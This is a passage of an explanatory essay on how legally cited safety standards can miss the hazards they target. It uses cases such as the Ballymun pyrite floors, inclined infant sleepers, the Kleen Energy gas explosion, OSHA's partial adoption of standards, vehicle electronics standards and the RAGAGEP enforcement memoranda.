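# How consensus standards written into law can miss the hazards they target

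## What is a consensus standard, and how does it gain legal force?

A consensus standard is a technical document that interested parties have agreed on inside a private standards body. It may specify the size of a bolt, the sulphur content of crushed rock or the steps a company takes to manage a danger. Nobody has to follow it unless a law or contract requires it, which is why American policy calls it a "voluntary consensus standard". Safety laws often do require it. The legislature sets a broad aim, such as that buildings must not endanger the people in them, and the law relies on a standard for the detail. Industry plays a large part in writing that detail.

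A firm can comply fully with the cited standard and people can still suffer the harm that lawmakers meant to prevent, because the standard covers a different product, leaves a decisive word open to interpretation, demands too little or predates the danger. Identifying these cases precisely requires four terms. A *hazard* is a possible source of harm. *Risk*, in safety engineering, is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, though some management standards define the word differently. A standard's *scope clause* says which products, activities and hazards it covers. *Applicability* is whether the standard legally binds a given party, product and activity on a given date.

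### Who writes standards, and what "consensus" requires

The best-known American writers of standards include ASTM International, which began with test methods for materials; the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA); UL, which grew out of a product-testing laboratory; and the American Petroleum Institute (API), which is also the oil and gas industry's trade association. ISO and IEC work internationally, with IEC covering electrical technology, and their members are national standards bodies. EU law recognises three European organisations. According to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026), CEN covers most sectors, CENELEC covers electrical technology, and ETSI covers telecommunications and information technology. Their experts come from industry, public authorities, consumer groups, trade unions, environmental organisations and universities.

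Procedures vary among standards bodies, but the usual steps are similar. A committee chooses a subject and assigns a small working group to draft the standard. The group circulates its draft, the committee's members vote on it, and those who vote against it give their reasons. The committee then responds to each objection, either by changing the text and voting again or by explaining why it won't change it. After the final vote, the body publishes the standard, and some years later it opens the text for revision.

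The US government sets its own criteria for a consensus process in Circular A-119, an instruction to federal agencies from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. OMB (2016) looks for openness to interested parties, balance among them, due process, an appeals process, and consensus, which it defines as "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity". Balance means that no single interest dominates the decisions. Due process includes adequate notice, time to review drafts, and access to other participants' objections.

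These guarantees cover only procedure, and so do the appeals that OMB requires. A committee member who thinks a draft misses a hazard can demand a fair hearing, but the Circular gives that member no right to a second opinion on the substance. OMB also lets each body set its own voting threshold.

In *Regulatory Use of Standards*, a study for the US National Bureau of Standards, the administrative lawyer Harter (1979) warned that consensus procedures do not by themselves produce a standard fit for regulation. An important group may stay away, qualified representatives may be hard to find, and a majority may overrule a minority on "political" grounds. Even when all the issues come up, Harter added, the committee may not settle them by the criteria the regulator has to apply, such as those for resolving doubt about a risk.

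The complaint behind that old warning is still current. In 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory told the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the writing of European AI standards. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission described close monitoring of the committee. It also said it had earlier told the group that the responsible department held no documents showing whom the experts work for, so the Commission's files could neither confirm nor refute the claim. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which two other business federations co-signed, calls for stronger representation of small and medium-sized companies.

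### Incorporation by reference in the United States

An American agency can make a standard legally binding by citing it in a regulation instead of printing its text there. This is called *incorporation by reference*. According to Bremer's *Incorporation by Reference in Federal Regulations* (2011), a draft report for the federal body that studies agency procedure, the law treats the cited text as though the Code of Federal Regulations contained it in full.

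For a rule to incorporate a standard by reference, the Director of the Federal Register must approve the reference, the people affected must have reasonable access to the material, and the reference must be to one particular edition. When the standards body publishes a new edition, the law still refers to the old one until the agency amends its rule, which usually requires another round of public notice and comment. Harter explains that agencies are cautious because they generally do not believe they may delegate regulatory power to private organisations, and a promise to adopt whatever a committee writes next would come close to that.

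When the Federal Aviation Administration finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, it issues a directive that orders an inspection or repair. The instructions are usually already in the manufacturer's service manual, and Bremer describes how the agency makes them compulsory by citing the relevant pages. A service manual is not a consensus standard, but citation gives legal force to both in the same way.

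Federal policy also favours consensus standards. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use them in place of government-written ones, unless this would be unlawful "or otherwise impractical". The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) interprets "impractical" broadly to include a standard that would be inadequate, ineffectual or less useful than another, and it lets the agency decide. Agencies therefore have wide legal room to refuse a weak standard, and they may also add their own requirements to one they adopt. But an agency that prefers a government-written standard to an available consensus standard must send OMB a report giving its reasons.

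Officials can try to improve a standard before it gains legal force. According to ASTM International's summary of the 2016 Circular, federal staff may debate, vote, register objections and chair committees, and their participation does not always mean that the government agrees with the result.

Compliance with an incorporated standard proves that a party has met that part of the regulation. The party may depart from the standard only if the regulation permits an alternative, which OMB recommends agencies consider allowing. Harter found that agencies also use standards in weaker ways, as a starting point for their own drafting, as advisory guidelines, or as a reason not to regulate because the voluntary standard seemed adequate. In that last case, a private document sets the level of public protection, although nobody is required to follow it.

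### Essential requirements and harmonised standards in the European Union

Since 1985 the EU has split the work differently, under what it calls the New Approach. Product legislation contains only "essential requirements" of safety and other public interests, and private bodies of experts and business representatives define the technical detail, as the case note *The harmonized standards before the ECJ* explains. The Commission sends a request to CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, reviews the finished text and, if it passes, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. The text is then a *harmonised standard* with full legal effect. A manufacturer who follows it gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means that authorities take the product to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. About 3,650 of some 27,000 European standards are harmonised, according to *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane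 de euro pe an din costurile*, a report by the Romanian news outlet Gândul.

A manufacturer may ignore the standard and show by other means that its product meets the law, but this is expensive because the firm must devise and defend its own tests. Gândul points out that standards therefore matter most to small companies, which can least afford to develop their own methods.

The legal status of these texts was unsettled until the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016). James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre at Ballymun in Dublin, to a specification that put the floors on 225 mm of compacted crushed rock, which Irish Asphalt supplied. Cracks then opened in the floors and ceilings until the building was unusable, and the repairs cost €1.5 million.

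Ireland's High Court traced the damage to pyrite, an iron sulphide mineral, in the rock. Tests on material from the building showed that the rock failed the Irish version of EN 13242:2002, the European standard for such aggregates, particularly on sulphur content. The High Court held that the supplier had broken its statutory duty to sell goods "of merchantable quality" and fit for their purpose. On appeal, the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the latter had the power to interpret a harmonised standard, and whether a judge must presume that goods that comply with one are sound.

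The Court answered yes to the first question. It held that a harmonised standard "forms part of EU law" once the Commission has published its reference, because the standard's provisions determine whether a product gets the presumption. This was so even though the standard was privately written, since the Commission had initiated, managed and monitored the work, and the standard had no legal effect until the Commission published the reference.

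For EN 13242, for example, the Commission issued its mandate in July 1998, CEN approved the text in September 2002, and the reference appeared in March 2003. The mandate listed the products and characteristics the standard was to cover. To add a characteristic, the committee had to propose it to the Commission, and its test methods could not deal with characteristics outside the mandate. Some omissions from a harmonised standard may therefore result from the Commission's list rather than from the committee's choices.

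The Court answered no to the second question. The presumption exists to let goods circulate freely between member states. It does not harmonise the law of sale, so an Irish judge need not presume that rock that met the standard was fit for its purpose, and may accept evidence other than the tests the standard prescribes.

Lawyers disagree about how broadly to read the phrase "part of EU law". Cuccuru's *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards* reads the case as extending the Court's jurisdiction and opening the way to closer judicial involvement in standardisation. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* limits the phrase to the Court's power to give preliminary rulings. Corporate Europe Observatory reads it much more broadly, arguing that standard-setting must now meet the transparency and accountability demands of public lawmaking. The narrow reading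 fits the Court's formal answer, which concerns only jurisdiction, but it has become harder to defend since the later Public.Resource.Org litigation over free public access to standards.

Under another passage of the judgment, which may matter more for gaps in standards, member states may not impose additional requirements on the marketing or use of a construction product that meets its harmonised standard. Germany had done so, and in 2014 the Court found it in breach. An American agency that notices a gap in a standard can add a rule of its own, but a national regulator in the EU generally has to lodge a formal objection to the standard and wait for the Commission to decide.

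The Commission cannot rewrite the text. It told the Ombudsman that its officials sit on the AI standards committee as observers without a vote, and that it has no power over technical content so long as the standard follows the proper procedure and matches the legislation. Its strongest option is to refuse publication. Under some laws, it can also adopt *common specifications*, its own technical rules for cases where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate.

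On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new standardisation regulation that would clarify when it may use common specifications and cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. Parliament and the Council have yet to consider it. In *Common Specifications*, Sweden's National Board of Trade had already recommended keeping common specifications for well-defined exceptions, with clearer safeguards on who takes part in drafting them.

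### Safe harbours and general duties

A *safe harbour* protects a party from liability or penalty if it follows a named standard or framework. A party may depart from the standard, but it then loses the protection. Depending on the wording of the law, compliance may give a complete defence, a presumption that the other side can rebut, or only a smaller fine.

In *James Elliott*, the Irish Supreme Court in effect asked whether the EU's presumption of conformity works as a safe harbour. The answer showed that the presumption gets a product onto the market but does not settle who pays if the product later does damage, unless another law gives it that effect.

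In the loosest of the four routes, the statute names no standard. It may require firms to follow good industry practice, or to sell goods that are fit for their purpose, and leave a court or inspector to decide what that means. A published standard then serves only as evidence. The Irish sale-of-goods law worked this way at Ballymun, where failure to meet the standard counted heavily against the supplier, but meeting it would not have obliged the judge to find in the supplier's favour. A firm may depart from the standard if it can persuade the court that what it did was just as good.

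The four routes compare as follows.

| Route | What compliance proves | Who may depart |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation by reference | The party has met that part of the regulation | No bound party, unless the regulation allows an alternative |
| Harmonised standard | A presumption that the product meets the legal requirements covered | Any manufacturer that can prove conformity another way |
| Safe harbour | A right to the protection that the law grants | Anyone willing to lose the protection |
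| General duty | Nothing conclusive; the standard is evidence | Anyone who can justify a different practice |

### Why governments rely on private standards

OMB supports the practice for reasons of expertise, cost and trade. People who make and test a product know things about it that officials do not. An agency that adopts an existing standard saves the expense of writing one, and firms avoid building one version of a product for the government and another for everyone else. Common standards also help goods cross borders. World Trade Organization rules oblige members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose.

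OMB makes a good case, but it presents goals and does not measure results. Cost and trade have no bearing on whether a standard addresses the right hazards. Expertise does, but only if the experts involved know about the hazard and have reason to raise it.

### When a standard leaves a gap

A *coverage gap* is the part of the hazard a law aims at that would remain if everyone bound by the cited standard followed it. The definition sets aside cheating and carelessness, which are problems of enforcement. It also gives a practical way to look for gaps. Take one harmful event, real or imagined, and ask:

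1. Does the standard's scope include this hazard, in this product and activity?
2. Did the law bind the party who could have prevented the harm, on the date in question?
3. Does a requirement address the way in which the harm came about, and strictly enough to prevent it?
4. Are the terms of that requirement definite, so that two competent inspectors would apply them alike?
5. Would the prescribed test detect the danger?

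A "no" to any of the five questions leaves a gap, however well the standard does on the others. For example, an excellent test is useless for a product outside the standard's scope. Suppose, for illustration, that each answer were "yes" for 90% of harmful events and that the answers were independent. All five would then be "yes" for only about 59% of events. Real answers are not independent, so this is not an estimate, but it shows how a standard can miss many harmful events even when each clause looks sound.

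Harter's 1979 advice to committees covers most of the same points. He wanted standards to state their purpose and scope, identify which parts were mandatory and which concerned safety rather than efficiency, and include feasible tests consistent with their requirements. He warned that if a test and a requirement diverge, nobody can tell which one is legally binding.

The Ballymun floors are a useful test of these questions because most of the answers are yes. The courts treated the rock as subject to EN 13242, and the contract bound the supplier. The standard sets categories of maximum total sulphur, and pyrite is a sulphur compound. Testing the right material eventually revealed the problem. On the facts the High Court found, the failure was mainly that the rock did not meet the standard.

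The fourth question is awkward because the sulphur clause begins with the words "when required", and the standard limits the need for chemical testing according to the application, end use or origin of the rock. Unless someone decides that a given load needs the test, pyrite-bearing rock could apparently reach a building site without a sulphur measurement and without breaching that clause.

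## How can a hazard fall outside a standard's scope or the law's reach?

At Ballymun the standard covered the rock and a contract bound the supplier. In other cases one of these conditions is missing. There is a *gap in scope* when the standard does not cover the cause of the harm, and a *gap in applicability* when the law does not bind the party who could have prevented the harm, or binds that party to only part of the standard.

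Many accidents involve both a gap in scope and a gap in applicability, which need different remedies. A committee can close a gap in scope by rewriting its standard, and an agency can sometimes close one by changing the text when it adopts the standard. But no change a committee makes to its standard can close a gap in applicability.

### Inclined sleepers and the bassinet rule

An inclined sleeper is a baby's bed with a sloping back, typically a fabric seat on a metal frame that may rock. Americans bought at least 722,000 a year, or roughly one for every five babies born. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency for household products, gave that estimate in *Safety Standard for Infant Sleep Products* (2021), the rule that finally regulated the sleepers.

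A 2008 statute requires this agency to turn voluntary standards for durable baby products into binding rules. Each rule must be "substantially the same as" the voluntary standard, or stricter if that would further reduce the risk of injury. Manufacturers must then have an outside laboratory test their products.

ASTM International published its standard for bassinets, the small beds used for young babies, in 2002. The agency made a stricter version binding in 2013. Among other things, the standard limits the slope of the sleep surface to 10 degrees from horizontal, requires sides high enough to prevent falls, and includes a test of whether the bed tips over when a toddler pulls on it.

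By about 2011, shops were also selling hammocks and sleepers with slopes of 10 to 30 degrees. With the agency's agreement, ASTM took these products out of its work on bassinets and began a separate standard for them, F3118, rather than treating the steeper slope as a defect.

The 10-degree limit was part of the definition of a bassinet, so a bed that sloped at 20 degrees was not legally a bassinet and did not have to meet the binding requirements on sides, stability and mattresses. Later evidence suggested that the slope that took the bed outside this stricter rule also made it dangerous.

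ASTM published F3118 in May 2015 and revised it four times by October 2017. The standard covered the right products, and its stated aims included preventing positional asphyxiation (suffocation caused by the body's position). But it allowed the slope, and compliance was voluntary.

In April 2017 the agency proposed to make F3118 binding. It knew of 657 incidents, including 14 deaths, between January 2005 and September 2016. Eight of the deaths had occurred in rocker-like sleepers, and in five of those the baby had rolled face down. The agency still concluded that F3118 addressed the main hazards, and it proposed only one change, to the definition of "accessory" sleepers, which attach to another product. The definition required a rigid frame, so it excluded a new product that had none. The change would close this small gap in scope but still allow slopes of up to 30 degrees.

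The Consumer Product Safety Commission never finalised that proposal. In June 2019 its staff recommended dropping it after reports of 42 more deaths, and by October the number had risen to 59. In November the agency published a revised proposal, *Safety Standard for Infant Sleep Products* (2019), which limited the slope to 10 degrees.

| Agency document | New incident reports on inclined sleepers | Deaths among them | Slope allowed |
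|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 proposal | 657 | 14 | 10 to 30 degrees |
| 2019 proposal | 451 | 59 | 10 degrees or less |
| 2021 rule | 71 | 10 | 10 degrees or less |

The three sets of reports add up to 1,179 incidents and 83 deaths, but they don't give a death rate. Some of the 451 incidents dated back as far as 2005 but reached the agency only after September 2016, so the jump from 14 deaths to 59 partly reflects late reporting. Staff also could not classify 28 of the 59 deaths because the records were unclear or contradictory, and another eight reports contained almost no detail.

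In 18 of the better-documented deaths, the baby started out lying face up and ended in a position that stopped its breathing. Eleven of these babies were not strapped in. One was strapped in and died slumped with its chin on its chest.

The agency hired Erin Mannen, a mechanical engineer who specialises in biomechanics, to find out whether the slope contributed. She placed ten babies on a crib mattress at 0, 10 and 20 degrees, and in seven inclined sleepers. Each baby spent at least a minute each on its back and front in every setting, in random order, while sensors recorded muscle activity and blood oxygen. If a baby's oxygen saturation fell below 95%, the researchers ended that test early.

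The babies' abdominal muscles worked significantly harder on the inclined surfaces. Mannen also found some evidence that the curled posture in a sleeper makes it easier for babies to roll over. She proposed that the babies who died had rolled onto their fronts by accident, struggled to keep their noses and mouths clear, tired sooner than they would have on a flat bed, and suffocated. She judged none of the seven products safe for sleep. She found few differences between a 10-degree incline and a flat mattress.

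Mannen's study tested ten babies for about a minute at a time, so it can support an explanation of how the deaths happened but can't show how often sleepers kill. Mannen did not test any angle between 10 and 20 degrees and recommended further study of that range. The agency's staff thought this unnecessary because they had concluded that a surface of no more than 10 degrees was safest. The 10-degree limit is precautionary, because the study supports rejecting 20 degrees and accepting 10 but doesn't show whether 12 is safe. The agency had a precedent in its own bassinet rule, and Canada's limit was stricter, at 7 degrees, although Canada let manufacturers sell steeper products as "nappers".

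The 2019 proposal largely reversed the 2011 separation. It deleted the word "inclined" from F3118 and required every infant sleep product not covered by another binding sleep standard to meet the bassinet rule.

ASTM tried to do the same but failed. Its subcommittee did not meet to discuss the proposal until August 2020, after the agency's staff sent a letter. In January 2021, six negative votes defeated a ballot to widen the scope of F3118 and limit the slope to 10 degrees. Some objectors thought the change was too broad and bad for innovation. Another objection was that nobody should vote on a wider scope before seeing the requirements that would go with it. That objection was reasonable, because a wider scope protects nobody unless the requirements suit the added products.

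The proposal also identified a second group of products that no standard covered. In-bed sleepers (soft-sided beds that parents put in their own bed), cardboard baby boxes, travel bassinets without legs and baby tents were too flat for F3118 and did not meet the definition of a bassinet. The Consumer Product Safety Commission counted 183 incidents with these flat products in 2019 and 2020, including 11 deaths. An estimated one million in-bed sleepers were sold each year.

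A binding standard covered hand-held carriers, but it did not address the hazards of sleeping in them, even when the manufacturer advertised the carrier as a bed.

The 2021 rule, in force since June 2022, covers any product marketed or intended as a sleeping place for babies up to five months old, unless one of five existing sleep standards covers it. The agency removed the word "freestanding" from the definition so that sellers could not avoid the rule by offering the bed as an attachment to another product. The rule matters most for new types of product, which could previously be sold for sleep without meeting any sleep standard but now have to meet the bassinet rule.

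The new scope still depends on marketing. It covers loungers, floor chairs and rockers only if they are marketed for sleep in their packaging, instructions or advertising, and a picture of a sleeping baby counts. A lounger that isn't marketed for sleep is excluded, even though a baby can fall asleep in it.

Congress went further than the agency on sloping beds. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, an act of 16 May 2022 banned inclined sleepers, with the ban to take effect within 180 days. It covers any product with a sleep surface steeper than ten degrees that is "intended, marketed, or designed" for the sleep of babies up to a year old. The ban would therefore cover a bed this steep sold only for babies over six months, which the agency's rule would not.

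The ban also applies "regardless of the date of manufacture". In 2021 the agency had noted that people were still selling discontinued, unrecalled sleepers second-hand. A safety law without such wording can leave older products in use for years. The question of whether a law covers older products also arises for AI systems sold before the EU's AI Act applies.

### Kleen Energy and the fuel gas code

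On 7 February 2010 workers were preparing the Kleen Energy power plant in Middletown, Connecticut, for its first start-up. New gas pipes contain rust and bits of metal from welding, which can damage a turbine. The crew cleared the pipes with a "gas blow", forcing natural gas through them at high pressure and letting it escape into the air with the debris.

The crew carried out 15 gas blows over about four hours, at around 650 pounds per square inch. The gas came out less than 20 feet above the ground, next to the main building, in a space crowded with equipment that probably slowed its dispersal. More than 50 people were inside the building, but only about 15 were involved in the blows. Welders were at work, the power was on and diesel-fuelled heaters were running. At about 11:15 the gas exploded. Six people died and at least 50 were injured.

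The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal body that investigates chemical accidents, published these findings in its *Urgent Recommendations* in June 2010. It found no situation in which a plant needed natural gas to clean pipes. Compressed air or nitrogen works just as well without creating a flammable cloud, and plants can also use air to push a scraping device called a "pig" through the pipe. Half the companies that answered the Board's survey used an alternative of this kind, though gas blows remained the most common method. Earlier gas blows had caused a fire at an Ohio power station in 2001 and an explosion at a California plant in 2003, though neither injured anyone.

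The obvious place for a ban was the National Fuel Gas Code, NFPA 54, which the National Fire Protection Association publishes jointly with the American Gas Association. More than 35 states had adopted it as law, and Connecticut used the 1996 edition. But the code explicitly exempted gas piping in power plants and any piping that operates above 125 pounds per square inch. Either exemption alone excluded the pipes at Kleen Energy, where the pressure was about five times that limit.

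NFPA 54 contained no rules on how to clean a pipe, so removing both exemptions would have brought the power plant under a code that still allowed a gas blow. An auditor who found only the exemptions would have missed that the code had no cleaning rules.

The Board then went through the other documents that might have applied.

| Document | Why it did not prevent the gas blow |
|---|---|
| NFPA 37, on gas turbines and engines | The association reads it as covering only pipes beyond the last shut-off valve before the turbine, a limit the text does not spell out; it also has no guidance on safe cleaning |
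| NFPA 850, on fire protection at power plants | It is only a recommended practice, and it sends the reader to NFPA 54, which exempts power plants |
| ASME B31.1, on power piping | It mentions cleaning with air or steam but does not forbid natural gas |
| Federal workplace rules on specific gases | They cover hydrogen, acetylene and liquefied petroleum gas, but not natural gas |
| Federal workplace rule on electric power | It covers operation and maintenance, not this construction work |
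| Federal workplace rule on highly hazardous chemicals | It exempts flammable gas used only as workplace fuel |

NFPA 850 advised power plant owners to comply with NFPA 54, but that code did not apply to power plants. Someone who checked only that NFPA 850 cited NFPA 54 would have recorded the piping as covered.

The three federal rules belong to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety at work. Each has a plausible reason for its limits, but none covered the country's most widely used fuel gas during the stage of a project when workers deliberately released it into the air. A state commission similarly concluded that many agencies had heavily regulated the construction project, but none had regulated how the crew cleaned the pipes. Rules that apply only once normal operation begins can miss earlier hazards, which is also a concern with AI models being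 tested before release.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked the fire association to delete the two exemptions from NFPA 54 and to require safer cleaning methods. The association chose to write a new standard, NFPA 56, instead. According to the Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, it did so because changing the scope of an existing code would have been slow and complicated, and a revised NFPA 54 would not have dealt adequately with gas hazards outside the utilities sector. The association developed and approved the first version of NFPA 56 in less than 24 weeks, compared with about 104 weeks for its normal process.

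NFPA 56 forbids cleaning pipes with flammable gas. It also requires written procedures and training for workers, which the Board had not asked the National Fire Protection Association to include. In 2013 the Board recorded that the association had exceeded its recommendation. The scope clause in the 2020 edition names "electric-generating plants" along with industrial, institutional and commercial sites. The current edition, *NFPA 56 Standard for Fire and Explosion Prevention During Cleaning and Purging* (2023), still covers the cleaning of both new and existing pipes.

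The new standard, NFPA 56, closed the gap in scope, but it did not automatically become law in states that had written NFPA 54 into theirs. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Adopting Certain Safety Recommendations of the Thomas Commission* (2011) prohibits anyone from using flammable gas to clean or blow the gas piping of an electric generating facility. The ban does not depend on any standard, so it cannot be weakened by a scope clause or a change of edition.

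There is no equivalent federal rule. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had urged OSHA to ban the practice nationally, but OSHA declined. According to the Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2021), OSHA planned to rely on its "general duty clause", which requires employers to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. It would use NFPA 56 and its own warning letter as evidence that employers knew of the danger and had a feasible way to avoid it. The Board closed the recommendation as "unacceptable action" more than ten years after making it.

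OSHA's approach gives NFPA 56 some legal weight, and an employer who ignored it would have a weak defense after an accident. But the agency has to build a case against each employer, whereas under a specific ban it would only have to show that the employer had used gas. The Board's objection therefore seems justified, even though the new standard's text is better than what the Board requested.

### When the law adopts only part of a standard

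Sometimes the law cites a standard but not the requirement in it that addresses the hazard. *Little-Known Secrets* (Coble, 2018), a guide to the standards that OSHA has incorporated by reference, gives the example of vehicle-mounted work platforms, the baskets on hydraulic arms that lift workers to power lines or street lamps.

OSHA's rule states that platforms acquired on or after 1 July 1975 "shall be designed and constructed in conformance with the applicable requirements" of a 1969 American standard, ANSI A92.2. Every part of that wording limits what the law takes over:

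- "Designed and constructed" brings in only the clauses on how to make the platform. If A92.2 also contains a clause on inspecting or operating it, this citation does not make that clause binding.
- The date excludes platforms that an employer acquired earlier.
- The reference to the 1969 edition excludes anything the committee added later.

Any duties an employer has on those other matters must come from elsewhere in OSHA's rules. An auditor who counts every clause of A92.2 as law will therefore overestimate the protection. It is safer to start from the sentence in the rule that cites A92.2 and mark only the clauses it covers.

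A general OSHA provision narrows the law's reach further by adopting only the mandatory provisions of an incorporated standard, meaning those with "shall" or similar wording. Coble's example is a hard hat standard whose appendix says that shells "should be cleaned with a mild detergent". OSHA cannot enforce that advice. This hardly matters for cleaning a hat, but it would matter a great deal if a committee had put its main safeguard in a "should" clause, perhaps because its members could not agree to make it compulsory.

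A standard written into law may also bind only certain industries. OSHA's rule for pulp, paper and paperboard mills adopts a 1965 safety code for lifts, which generally forbids freight lifts from carrying passengers. Coble describes an accident in which 14 employees were riding a freight lift when a bearing failed and the lift fell about 45 feet. The code's prohibition addresses that danger, but OSHA's rule makes it binding only on the mills. A factory in another industry with an identical lift would face the same prohibition only if another rule or a local building code imposed it.

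Someone who looks up a machine by its everyday name may find a binding rule for a different machine. In everyday industrial use, a "manlift" is an aerial platform, but in OSHA's rules it is a moving belt with steps and handholds that carries people between floors.

The sentence in a rule that cites an outside document can also extend the law further than a reader might expect. OSHA requires employers to follow the manufacturer's printed instructions for arc welding machines. One owner's manual tells users to check the labels and clean out dust every six months, so those steps become legal duties although OSHA didn't write them. OSHA's manlift rule cites a 1956 code for fixed ladders, and that code cites four more standards. According to Coble, whether those four standards are also law depends on the wording of both the rule and the code.

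### Vehicles that work as designed

In the cases so far, the scope clause left out a product or an activity. A standard can also cover a whole product but leave out one cause of harm, as happened with road vehicle electronics.

ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, is the main international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Engineers list the ways a system could fail, such as brakes that engage without a command. They rate each failure by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure matters, and whether the driver could keep control. The rating determines how rigorous the design and testing must be.

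Suppose a car's automatic braking relies on a camera and on software trained to recognise obstacles. A pale lorry crosses the road against a bright sky, the software classifies it as sky, and the car does not brake. The camera and wiring work, and the software runs as its designers specified, but the system they built cannot reliably recognise this scene.

ISO 26262 defines a malfunction relative to a system's design intent, so a braking system that fails to brake has not necessarily malfunctioned under the standard, though it has in ordinary speech. The standard's scope clause also excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. A manufacturer could therefore carry out the whole process correctly and never have to ask whether the camera detects obstacles well enough.

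ISO 21448, published as a preliminary specification in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022, addresses this second cause. It deals with the "safety of the intended functionality", which covers hazards caused by an inadequate specification or the technology's limits, as well as misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as a driver trusting the system too much. Engineers look for conditions that trigger a dangerous response, like the pale lorry, and reduce the risk from those they find. They must also search for dangerous situations nobody has thought of. They can't know when they have found them all, so the manufacturer must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

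ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It builds on both earlier standards and adds guidance on machine learning, including choosing training data, testing trained models and monitoring after the vehicle is on the road. For the braking system, this means checking whether the training images included enough pale lorries under bright skies. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard needs.

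UN Regulation No. 157 governs systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. It sets its own requirement that the system be free of unreasonable risk, and it has assessors examine the manufacturer's evidence. The assessors must be competent in ISO 26262 and the preliminary version of ISO 21448, but the regulation does not treat compliance with either standard as proof that the car is safe.

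An assessor who follows the regulation can challenge a manufacturer over a camera that works as designed but fails to detect a lorry. How strict that challenge is depends on how the assessor interprets "unreasonable risk".

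## What happens when a decisive term is left undefined?

The UN regulation on lane-keeping systems requires assessors to decide what counts as "unreasonable risk". Many safety laws depend on a term like this, and whoever defines it, often someone who did not write the law, decides how much protection the law provides.

Three faults of wording can have this effect:

- **An undefined term.** Neither the law nor the standard explains the word. The firm that must comply picks a meaning first. An inspector may later disagree, and a court may overrule them both, often after the harm has happened. California's law on advanced AI models leaves "industry-consensus best practices" open in this way.
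- **A mismatched definition.** The standard and the law use the same word in different senses, as the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act do with "risk". An assessor who certifies a firm against the standard applies the committee's meaning, which therefore prevails until a regulator or court insists on the law's. This fault is easy to miss because each document looks complete on its own.
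- **Uncertain force.** Readers understand what the clause recommends but don't know whether they have to do it. The usual culprit is "should". OSHA's general provision settles the matter for standards incorporated by reference, but when a law refers more loosely to good practice, the enforcing agency decides, typically in instructions to its inspectors.

### OSHA and "good engineering practices"

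OSHA's process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, applies to workplaces that handle highly hazardous chemicals. Its exemption for fuel gas excluded the pipes at Kleen Energy. Employers must document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", which the industry shortens to RAGAGEP, and must follow the same practices when they inspect and test it.

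OSHA's process safety management rule does not define "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices" (RAGAGEP), as OSHA's director of enforcement acknowledged in a memorandum to his regional offices, *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement* (Galassi, 2015). He pointed inspectors to a definition from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry group, which bases such practices on established codes, standards, technical reports and recommended practices. The definition leaves employers to choose among these documents. For example, an API practice and an ISO standard on installing relief valves have similar but not identical requirements, and OSHA accepts either.

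Employers may also write internal standards. Inspectors sometimes cited ammonia refrigeration plants under API relief-valve practices that did not apply to them.

Most published practices mix "shall" and "should", so the memorandum had to specify what each word meant for enforcement. Eleven months later, Galassi (2016) withdrew it and issued a different one under the same title.

| Wording or document | 2015 memorandum | 2016 memorandum |
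|---|---|---|
| "Shall" or "shall not" | OSHA presumes that a departure is a violation | OSHA still presumes a violation, but the employer may explain why its approach is good practice |
| "Should" | The inspector checks whether the employer's alternative is at least as protective, and whether the employer documented this | OSHA presumes no violation; the inspector checks whether the approach is good practice, and the employer need not document the departure |
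| "Should not" | OSHA presumes that following the disfavoured practice is a violation | OSHA presumes no violation |
| Employer's internal standard | It must protect at least as well as published practices | It must itself represent recognised and generally accepted good practice |

Suppose a published practice says that a relief valve "should not" have a shut-off valve beneath it, and a refinery installs one anyway. An inspector in 2015 would have started by presuming that the refinery had broken the law, but an inspector in late 2016 would not have, even though the wording of the regulation had not changed.

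The 2015 version drew objections from the employers' side. Chemical Facility Security News (2015), a blog, complained that OSHA had not explained how a plant could rebut the presumption about "shall" if it had found the published practice unsafe for its equipment or found a safer alternative. It also noted that the inspector would judge whether an employer's reasoning on "should" was good enough. OSHA Law Blog's *Eight Tips for Addressing OSHA's New Enforcement Guidance on RAGAGEP* (2015) advised employers to check the verb in each provision and be ready to explain how any alternative protected their workers.

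This discomfort had a fair legal basis. OSHA's interpretation letters cannot create new obligations, as the 2015 memorandum stated, but employers who ignored a recommendation now had to justify themselves against the benchmark it set.

Galassi described the 2016 version as a clarification with no substantive change in policy, and Safety+Health's *OSHA issues memorandum on Process Safety Management* reported it in similar terms. That description is nearly right for "shall" but hard to accept for "should" and "should not", because OSHA dropped a presumption of guilt for one of those terms and an expectation of paperwork for the other. Employers still choose the practice, but OSHA decides how much they must prove to justify it, and can change that requirement by memorandum.

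### "Filler material" at Grenfell Tower

Grenfell Tower was a concrete block of flats in London. A refurbishment between 2012 and 2016 covered its outside walls with insulation and panels of aluminium sheet around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. On 14 June 2017, a fire that began in a kitchen spread over the outside of the building and killed many residents. Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan (2024) concluded in *Phase 2 Report*, the public inquiry's final report, that the panels were the main reason the fire spread so fast.

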